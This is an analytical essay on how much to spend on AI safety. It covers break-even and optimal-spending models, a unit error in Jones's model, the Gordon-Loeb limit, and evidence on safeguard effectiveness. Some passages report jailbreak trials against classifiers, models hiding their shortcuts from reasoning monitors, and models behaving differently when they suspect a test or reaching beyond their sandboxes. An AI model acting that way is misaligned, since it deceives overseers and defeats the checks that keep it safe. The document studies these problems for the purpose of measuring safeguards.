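A funder can make such a claim easier to check by asking for the steps between the money and the result. Suppose the $10 billion of AI work has a 1 in 10 chance of producing a much better safety technique, there is a 1 in 5 chance that developers would adopt it, and adoption would cut a 1% risk of catastrophe by a tenth. Multiplying these gives an expected risk reduction of 0.002 percentage points, slightly above the break-even value of 0.0015. These inputs are invented, but someone with relevant knowledge could dispute each one. If any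 one of them is twice as high as it should be, the work is not worth its cost.

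## The most worth paying and the best amount to spend

Break-even analysis tests whether a safety measure of a given size is worth buying. It doesn't determine the best amount to spend on AI safety, and a budget can pass the break-even test and still be much too large.

Suppose a government can buy safety research in blocks of $10 billion. The first block lowers the expected harm from AI by $48 billion, and each later block lowers it by half as much as the one before.

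| Total spent | Benefit of the last block | Total benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $48 billion | $48 billion | $38 billion |
| $20 billion | $24 billion | $72 billion | $52 billion |
| $30 billion | $12 billion | $84 billion | $54 billion |
| $40 billion | $6 billion | $90 billion | $50 billion |
| $90 billion | $0.2 billion | $95.8 billion | $5.8 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $95.9 billion | −$4.1 billion |

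The government should stop at $30 billion, because the fourth block costs $10 billion and brings only $6 billion of benefit. A $90 billion programme still passes the basic rule if the only alternative is doing nothing, even though its last $60 billion brings only $11.8 billion of benefit.

For AI risk, *The Economics of p(doom)* estimates the most that humanity should be willing to pay, and Jones estimates the best amount to spend. Both estimates are very large, but only Jones has to assume something about how well the spending works.

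### The price of removing the risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* compares two futures in which AI has taken over the main economic decisions. In the first, AI might kill everybody, while in the second it is certainly safe but people permanently give up a fixed share of their annual consumption. The willingness to pay is the share that makes the two futures equally good. This share is a maximum acceptable cost because the payment is assumed to remove the whole risk.

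The paper uses logarithmic utility for this calculation, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If the only danger is a probability p of immediate extinction, the paper's definitions give the share w as

w = 1 − exp[−p × (ln C + g/r)]

Here C is today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which life has no value, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and r is the rate at which the planner discounts future utility. A richer future raises w because extinction would destroy more value.

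The lowest risk in the paper's main comparison is a 1% chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, or about 2% in total. Removing this risk would be worth at least 12% of consumption a year. With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year, which AI might make possible, it would be worth 25%. In that case, a programme that removed half of the risk would be worth about 13% of consumption, and one that removed a hundredth of it would be worth about 0.3%.

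These figures depend heavily on C. The paper describes C as a multiple of subsistence consumption, but its results fit a value of about 47,000, which would put subsistence at $1 a year for somebody who consumes $47,000 a year. Raising subsistence to $1,000 would lower the 25% to about 18% and the 12% to about 5%.

The choice of utility function matters even more. In the same paper, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction in return for growth of 30% a year is 45% with logarithmic utility and a 3% discount rate. It falls to 0.28% if extra consumption loses value somewhat faster, as most of the studies the paper cites suggest. In that case, the planner would also give up nearly all consumption to avoid extinction, so the paper treats its logarithmic results as a lower bound.

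### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical American who lives through one dangerous period, which lasts ten years in the baseline. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or does not. During the period the person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and afterwards survivors consume everything they earn. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u(c) is the utility of consumption during the period, δ(x) is the risk of extinction, V is the utility of the rest of life, and β discounts V because it comes later.

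Spending can remove only part of the risk. If n is the number of years' income that the person spends on safety in total, Jones's risk function is equivalent to

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ]

The initial risk is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. The effectiveness parameter ξ is the share of this reducible risk that spending one year's income would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ and ξ are both 0.5, so half a percentage point of the risk is reducible. One year's income removes half of that, and a second year's income removes half of what is left.

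At the best amount of spending, one more dollar is worth the same whether the person consumes it or spends it on safety:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the utility of another dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. Economists call this equation the first-order condition. Jones assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, so someone who has given up half of their consumption values another dollar four times as much as before.

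| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Initial risk of extinction | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the reducible risk that one year's income removes | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million–$15 million |
| Length of the dangerous period | 10 years | 5–20 years |

A value of $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. Jones lowers this multiple because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives and later years count for slightly less. That leaves about 122 years of consumption, or $6.8 million. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

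With these inputs, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of its income on AI safety every year for ten years. The risk of extinction would fall from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives the following results:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of income to spend | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
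| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| One year's income removes 20% of the reducible risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One year's income removes 80% of the reducible risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
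| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the inputs at random from the ranges above. The best share averaged 8.1% of income. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

### More effective spending can mean less of it

As effectiveness rises in Jones's table, the best share of income to spend rises from 7.2% to 15.8% and then falls to 12.5%. The share starts low because spending that hardly works isn't worth much of a sacrifice. It eventually falls because a smaller budget removes nearly all the reducible risk, so spending more would add little. At 12.5% of income, the most effective programme removes 87% of the reducible risk, whereas the baseline programme removes 67% at a higher cost.

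The most worth paying for a given programme, by contrast, always rises with its effectiveness. If safety research turns out to work better than expected, that is a reason to accept a higher price for any particular project, but it could also be a reason to cut the total budget.

Jones also works out when the best amount is zero. This happens if even the first dollar would be worth more as consumption, which in his model is approximately when

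ξ × T × W < 1

T is the length of the period in years, and W is the value, in years of income, of removing all of the reducible risk. At the baseline, W is 0.6 and the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the left side would be 0.6 and Jones would recommend spending nothing. An initial risk of 0.1% would also bring the left side below 1.

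### A problem with the units

Jones's baseline result seems to conflict with his inputs. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years amounts to 1.58 years of income. But removing all of the reducible risk is worth only 0.6 years of income, and the programme removes two-thirds of that risk.

The conflict is also clear in dollars. At $56,000 a head, the programme costs about $88,000 per person and lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. That reduction is worth $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million, or $23,000 at Jones's adjusted value of $6.8 million. The programme therefore costs roughly three to four times what it is worth.

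The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures spending as a share of income over a ten-year period, and accordingly treats one year's income as a tenth of a unit in a footnote. But he measures the value of life in single years of income, which makes it 122 when it should be 12.2. His equation gives the published 15.8% with 122 and zero with 12.2.

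A simpler calculation shows why. Spending one year's income per person, $56,000, halves a reducible risk of 0.5 percentage points, so it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. Each expected life saved therefore costs about $22 million, more than twice the $10 million at which Jones values a life. Even the first dollar, which reduces risk the most, saves lives at about $16 million each. Jones also divides the value of life by consumption but reports spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), which was about $85,000 a head. Using GDP throughout would raise the $22 million to $34 million.

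The factor of T in the condition for spending nothing has the same origin. Without it, the left side is 0.3 instead of 3, which reverses whether the baseline meets the condition.

The literature on the paper does not include this check, and later accounts repeat the original results. Jones's slides from August 2025 use the same calibration, in which spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that optimal spending averages slightly more than 8% of GDP and is zero in about a third of cases. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the published chapter, still concludes in its abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. Impatient_Longtermist relies on the same results to argue for far more spending.

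### What remains of the conclusion

The initial risk and the value of life enter Jones's equation only as a product, so dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. This makes the results easy to correct:

| Initial risk of extinction | Best share with Jones's units | Best share with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
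| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With Jones's other baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. Someone who accepts the 5% median from one version of the survey of AI researchers should still want to spend 8.3% of income a year. Jones presented 1% as a cautious starting point that already justified large spending, but that claim no longer holds because 1% is below the threshold.

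Most of the variations in his table also drop to zero, but the one that counts a future generation still justifies spending about 5% of income. A rough calculation with matching units gives positive spending in about 15% of simulated cases instead of 67%, and the average share falls below 1%.

These zeros depend on Jones's guess about effectiveness and on the shape of the risk function. In that function, the first dollar reduces risk only about 1.4 times as much as the average dollar in the first year's income. Real budgets are a tiny fraction of that income. If researchers have a few cheap and promising projects, early spending could save lives for far less than $16 million each, even if later spending does not.

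Shulman and Thornley's package, for example, costs about $2.2 million per expected American life saved, a tenth of the average cost over the first year's income in Jones's baseline. The two figures are compatible if the best measures are cheap and returns fall steeply after that. But both rest on assumed effects, so the gap between them mostly reflects uncertainty about the cost of saving a life.

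Jones also makes a rougher calculation that does not use the risk function, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life. The effectiveness figure of 0.01 is an elasticity, the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The calculation puts optimal spending at at least 1.8% of income, but correcting a mismatch in the units lowers this to 0.18%. For the United States, that is still tens of billions of dollars a year, more than a hundred times what the world spent on AI safety in 2024, so a very large increase could be worthwhile if the elasticity is right.

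At the end of his August 2025 slides, Jones says that spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years, that spending would total $1 trillion. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each, it would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. Under Jones's baseline risk function, it would lower the risk by about 0.01 points. The proposal is reasonable for someone who thinks the first $100 billion a year would work three times as well as that, but nothing in the model supports that assumption.

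Counting people outside the United States would change the answer more than any of these adjustments. If the United States paid the full cost and the spending protected all 8 billion people in the world, the figure would fall from $22 million per life to about $0.9 million.

### The 37% limit from computer security

A result from the economics of computer security offers an independent check on numbers like these. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a company should spend to protect information. In their model, the company loses L if an attacker gets in, which happens with probability v if the company spends nothing. Spending z lowers that probability to S(z), and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the last. For the two families of functions they studied, the best amount to spend was never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss vL.

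The exponential function S(z) = v × e^(−kz), which has the same shape as the reducible part of Jones's risk, shows where the number comes from. Let m be the fall in expected loss that the first dollar buys, so that m = kvL. The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss, which gives

z / (vL) = (ln m) / m

If m is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing. At m = 2 it should spend 35% of the expected loss, and at m = e, about 2.7, it should spend 37%. After that the share falls, to 23% at m = 10 and 5% at m = 100, because a very effective defence removes most of the expected loss for little money. Jones found the same rise and fall.

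Later work showed that the limit holds for any function whose logarithm is convex, which means roughly that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Suppose the best amount is z and it leaves an expected loss of q. At that point the last dollar prevents one dollar of loss, which is a share 1/q of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, so the original expected loss, vL, must be at least q × e^(z/q). This expression is at least e × z for any q, so z is at most vL/e.

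In Jones's baseline, the reducible expected loss is about $34,000 per person, so the limit on total spending is about $12,600. His result of $88,000 is seven times that limit. Jones's model satisfies the condition on the risk function, and his assumption that sacrifices become more painful as they grow can only lower the best amount. The best amount in his baseline is below the limit, because the first dollar prevents only 42 cents of expected loss.

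The limit fails when spending does not have steadily diminishing returns. In 2006, Jan Willemson constructed counterexamples in which the best amount was as high as 50% of the expected loss, and close to 100% under slightly weaker assumptions. For instance, if every $1 billion spent prevents $1.1 billion of expected loss until no risk is left, the best budget is 91% of the expected loss. Kjell Hausken showed the same year that the limit can also fail if early spending achieves little and later spending more.

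Some AI safety work may have little value until it is complete. A data centre with one unguarded entrance offers much less than half the protection of a finished one, and a method for controlling advanced AI might be useless until researchers have solved its hardest part. If only a complete $30 billion programme can eliminate an expected loss of $40 billion, the only sensible budgets are zero and $30 billion, which is 75% of the loss. The 37% limit is a good reason to be wary of large budgets for work that can grow gradually, such as testing or monitoring, but it does not apply to a project that works only when it is complete.

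The company in Gordon and Loeb's model is also indifferent to risk, faces one kind of attack and bears the whole loss itself. If a developer can lose only $100 billion of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the most worth paying is a hundredth as much for the developer as for society. At a 1% probability of catastrophe, the developer's limit is $370 million and society's is $37 billion. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the model to controls on what AI agents may do, which raises the same question of whose losses to count.

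### Objections from other economists

Lashkari, the discussant of Jones's paper, praised it for not abandoning an important problem for lack of data, but he questioned most of its components. He rewrote Jones's first-order condition in dollars, so that at the best amount, one more dollar of spending per person should lower each person's risk of death by 1 in 10 million. He also compared two of the paper's results. An elasticity of 0.01 implies spending about $1,000 per person, while the full model implies spending 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. Lashkari did not raise the problem with the units, but his version of the condition makes it easier to see, because in Jones's baseline even the first dollar lowers the risk by only about 1 in 16 million.

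Lashkari also doubts the comparison with Covid-19. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, and suggests that AI risk could justify at least as much. Lashkari replies that the deaths in a pandemic and the costs of preventing them are both fairly clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Climate change may be a closer parallel. The United States spends around 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting it, even though its trends are more predictable. Another weakness of the pandemic comparison is that about 1.3 million Americans died despite the 4% sacrifice, so the death rate doesn't measure how many lives the sacrifice saved. Jones himself says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

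Lashkari also criticises the survey behind the 5% estimate. He lists several biases that could distort researchers' answers, including overconfidence and the wording of the questions. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who thinks the survey focuses on how much to worry instead of analysing the risk carefully. This criticism matters more after the correction to the units, because the case for large spending now depends on a risk of several percent. Lashkari notes that AI could also cause disasters that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. Jones's model leaves these out, so it could understate the value of safety measures that prevent them.

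In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) compares Jones's recommendations with what governments have spent to avoid extinction. By her estimate, the United States has spent at most $3 billion on defence against asteroids, which lowered the chance of one wiping out its population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. With 340 million people, that is roughly $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the value Jones's calculation suggests. Countries outside the United States and Europe spend almost nothing, even though an asteroid could kill their citizens too.

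The $750,000 figure is the average price of the lives saved, so it does not show that Americans value their lives at only that much when the danger is extinction. The average price equals the most the government would pay only if the government could have bought more at the same price and chose not to. Chevalier assumes constant returns for this reason, and acknowledges that diminishing returns would raise the implied value. Her evidence is more persuasive about politics. Governments spend little on asteroid defence even though it is popular and has a well-defined technology. Countries are even more tempted to leave AI safety to others, because those that hold back lose the economic benefits of faster development.

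Lashkari's most basic objection is to treating safety as something people buy separately from AI. Most of the risk-reduction proposals he looked at would also affect how AI develops. He puts AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so under Jones's baseline the country would spend about 16 times as much on making AI safe as on building it. It is hard to imagine what such a budget would pay for. A rule that delays a dangerous model might cost the government very little but the economy a great deal, and the cost to the economy would depend on how good the model would have been.

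## What is known about how well AI safety measures work

Jones had to guess how much risk his safety budget would remove, because nobody has measured the effect of any AI safety measure on the probability of a catastrophe. Developers have measured how well particular safeguards perform in tests. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and tried them on one of its models. It reported that 86% worked without classifiers and 4.4% worked with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But to apply the basic rule, an analyst would need to know how much the classifiers lower the chance that somebody uses the model to cause a disaster.

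### From a test score to a lower risk

The effect on disasters is likely to be well below 95%. Requests in everyday use differ from those in the test. Attackers adapt to a safeguard, and developers go on to use it with stronger models than the one they tested. Some of the attackers whom the classifiers stop will get the same help elsewhere. An analyst can estimate how much of the effect remains after each of these losses and multiply:

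reduction in risk = p₀ × e × a × b × c

Here p₀ is the starting risk, e is the effect in the test, a is the share of that effect that remains in everyday use, and b is the share that remains against people who adapt. The last factor, c, is the share of the harm that attackers could not cause in some other way.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody uses a particular model to cause a disaster within ten years. The 95% below comes from Anthropic's test, and the other ranges are invented.

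| Step | Low estimate | High estimate | Reduction in risk so far (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the test | 95% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Share that remains in everyday use | 60% | 90% | 0.57–0.86 |
| Share that remains against people who adapt | 20% | 80% | 0.11–0.68 |
| Share of harm that attackers could not cause another way | 10% | 50% | 0.011–0.34 |

If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the maximum acceptable cost of the classifiers is between $1.1 billion and $34 billion. Mistaking the test score for the effectiveness would give a maximum of $95 billion.

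The invented ranges span factors of 1.5, 4 and 5, so the final range spans a factor of 30. All three estimates are unlikely to be at the bottom of their ranges at once. If the errors are independent, and each range covers the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve), then the middle 90% of the result spans a factor R, where

(ln R)² = (ln 1.5)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 5)²

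This makes R about 9, and the reduction in risk roughly 0.02 to 0.18 percentage points. Independence is a generous assumption because a skilled attacker is more likely both to get past the classifiers and to manage without the model. If the starting risk is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, R rises to about 24.

### Published costs and effects

Developers have published test results for several safeguards, but some give more detail about the costs than others. The cases below come from Anthropic and from Moonshot, a Chinese developer whose model Kimi K3.1 Pro anyone can download and modify.

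| Safeguard | Effect in tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers (2025) | Successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% | 23.7% more computing power, and 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Anthropic's second-generation classifiers (2026) | Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | About 1% more computing power, and refusal of 0.05% of harmless requests |
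| New cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 (2026) | Blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases | More interruptions to harmless coding work |
| Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training (2026) | Hacking-test score of 81.0% instead of 90.5% | Not measured in the reported test |

The drawbacks of a safety measure are generally easier to measure than its effectiveness, because a company can meter its own computing power and count refusals in ordinary traffic. But the 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals amounts to only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in Anthropic's sample and was not statistically significant. The computing figures are more reliable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts the extra computing power for the new classifiers at 3.5% of what the old ones needed. That works out at 0.8% of the computing power needed to run the model, close to the 1%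 that Anthropic gives.

The new classifiers are clearly cheaper, but how much safer they are is less certain. Testers spent 1,700 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful questions. In a public trial of the first classifiers, participants found one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,700 hours of testing would find none 63% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of an improvement. The rate of serious vulnerabilities is better evidence, since it was the lowest of any technique Anthropic had evaluated.

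Safeguards can inconvenience users by blocking harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. If Anthropic is right, users now get the same protection with much less inconvenience. However, the number of blocks is only a rough measure of inconvenience, because some of the blocked requests were harmful.

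When a safeguard diverts a harmless request, the user gets an answer from a weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder for any model, so the safeguards may not account for the whole gap.

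Moonshot's measure instead makes the model itself less capable. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from the training data and compared the result with a similar version that lacked this protection. This is a better comparison than one between successive models, which differ in many other ways. The protected version's score was only about a tenth lower, but its failure rate was twice as high, at 19% rather than 9.5%. Neither figure measures how many fewer attacks people will carry out with the model.

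K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement the unfiltered version would have brought. It probably also made the model less useful for finding flaws in one's own software, a use Moonshot gives as a benefit of open models.

### Attackers who keep trying

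Anthropic's 4.4% is the share of attempts that succeed, but harm depends on how many attackers eventually succeed. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Classifiers that stop 95% of attacks would therefore stop only about one in ten of these persistent attackers. In practice, an attack that has failed once tends to fail again, and a company can investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers, so the share of persistent attackers who succeed should be lower.

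The public trial showed that persistent attackers can get past a model's safeguards. In February 2025 Anthropic offered prizes to anyone who could get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 participants got past at least one question.

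Anthropic points out that the trial was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have responded to successful attacks. Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent. In Anthropic's later tests, some cut a model's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. But a state weapons programme could work on the problem for far more than 3,700 hours, and it would not report what it found.

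The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 of the most advanced systems. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system remained vulnerable. The value of such an improvement can depend heavily on the attacker. Ten hours of expert work at $200 an hour costs $2,000, which might stop an amateur who lacks the skill or patience but would hardly matter to a well-funded group.

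### What attackers could do instead

A safeguard can work almost perfectly and still prevent very little harm. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model and trained a new cybersecurity classifier in response. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

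If that is right, c in the formula is close to zero for this technique, and blocking it over 99% of the time has almost no effect on the world's risk. The classifier still causes more frequent interruptions for programmers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger while it was trying to get its model back on the market. Even so, its comparison with other models is the kind of evidence needed to estimate effectiveness.

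Anthropic has proposed that the industry score each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs, and how easily people can find it. These scores would help a company decide which problem to fix first. Someone would still have to convert a score into a probability of harm to compare the cost of a fix with its benefit.

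### Measures that hide the problem

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use other AI systems to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

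The penalty weakened the check on the model's behaviour. A monitor that relied entirely on mentions in the reasoning could have caught up to 88.8% of shortcuts before the penalty but only up to 63.6% afterwards. Anyone who counted only the open shortcuts would have missed this and concluded that the penalty worked well.

Mowshowitz explains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google now avoids training its models directly against its monitors. Google therefore gives up an easy way to reduce the misbehaviour that the monitors find, which is to penalise the model for it. To measure the effect of such a penalty properly, researchers need some evidence that is beyond its influence, such as the files a model altered or the commands it ran.

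### Why results may not carry over to later models

A safeguard tested on one model may work less well on the next. Researchers can measure part of this problem by asking models to change how they write their reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words. A model that can do this easily might also be able to hide its intentions from a monitor. In March 2026, Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reported that 13 models followed such instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, which was reassuringly low at the time.

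These rates have since risen. On reasoning of moderate length, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol. Astra may well behave better, but if its misbehaviour has become harder to detect, the fall in warnings overstates the improvement.

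*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. One of these is how much reasoning a model writes down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that models with longer written reasoning are easier to monitor. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any reasoning, and that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

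Models also write more often that they may be in a test, which makes results like those of Anthropic's sandbox tests harder to interpret. These tests place a model in a restricted computer environment and measure how often it uses files or passwords from outside. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, a fall of 92%. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. In AISI's own tests, a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. If the model behaves better when it expects a test, the reduction will be smaller in real use.

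Tests can also understate how safely models behave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the tests were useful for ranking models. But applying the basic rule requires an estimate of how often the harm will happen, which a ranking doesn't provide.

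Rare failures are hard to measure. If a model completes n independent tasks without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 54,000 tasks without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would fail more than 50 times a day. The calculation assumes that monitoring detects every failure and that future tasks resemble past ones.

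The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly finds that tests done before a model's release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. It also finds limited evidence about how well safeguards work in the real world. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says it is poorly understood how well many monitoring techniques work and what their limits are.

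Decay lowers the most worth paying for a measure whose cost comes mainly at the start. Suppose that a monitoring system reduces the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points in its first year. If it kept working equally well for five years, it would be worth about $5 billion. If it lost 30% of its remaining effect each year as new models replaced old ones, the total reduction would be

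0.01 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴) ≈ 0.028 percentage points

and the system would be worth $2.8 billion. A developer that can update the system cheaply might avoid much of this loss. Moonshot has less chance to do so, because it can't recall or update copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Expert estimates where no test is possible

Researchers can't test a research programme or a new law on 10,000 prompts the way they can test an AI model, so estimates of the effects of such measures rely on expert judgement. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) provides one of the few direct estimates. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

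The median expert put this risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The estimate fell from 1.5% to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Together, the two measures would thus reduce the annual risk by 1.1 percentage points, which means at least 1,100 fewer expected deaths a year. At $10 million per life, they would be worth at least $11 billion a year if everyone's life counts equally. The figures don't divide this value between the classifiers and the DNA screening, and a developer that credited all of it to its classifiers would overstate their effect.

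The experts' answers may also be imprecise. Most of them expected AI to reach the virology benchmark between 2030 and 2050, but tests in 2025 suggested it had already done so. They may still be good judges of how much DNA screening would help, which is closer to their own work.

Even one person's estimate for AI safety research can span a wide range, such as Sempere's guess of 1 to 200 basis points for the whole field. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to assess how the ability to oversee AI is likely to change. Interviews like these can identify which methods are likely to fail, but a funder would also need to estimate how much a given grant would help.

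Experts can agree on the percentage by which a law would reduce a risk but disagree about the absolute reduction, because their estimates of the original risk differ. The extinction forecasts that Clancy compared differed by a factor of 140.

Forecasts that depend on a policy need particular care because governments may be more likely to adopt strict rules when the danger is greater. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is very dangerous, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it is much safer, with a 1% risk. A law would halve the risk in either case. Governments would pass it 90% of the time if AI is very dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not.

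A forecaster who believes all this should put the risk at 3.6% if the law passes and 1.2% if it does not. Anyone comparing the two figures would conclude that the law makes a catastrophe three times as likely, although the forecaster believes it halves the risk. A survey can avoid this mistake by asking about a law whose passage depends on a coin toss. The forecaster would then give 1.4% with the law and 2.8% without it, and the difference of 1.4 percentage points is the forecaster's estimate of the law's effectiveness.

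## Overestimated effects and measures that do harm

Even when the errors in a set of estimates average to zero, the estimate for the measure a funder chooses will tend to be too high. Funders choose the measures that look best, and a measure can look best because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high.

Suppose a funder compares 30 research projects that would each lower the risk of some catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. The errors in the funder's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04 points. On average, the highest of the 30 estimates will be about 0.10 points, five times the true effect.

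Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It gets worse as the number of options grows. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the overestimate averages about 85% of the standard deviation of the errors when picking the best-looking of three options, and about twice the standard deviation when picking from 30.

The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because the option chosen is then usually the best one. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring options were one standard deviation apart, the best option was chosen 73% of the time and the average overestimate was 0.54 standard deviations, according to *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). When they were three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate was 0.07. The original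 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

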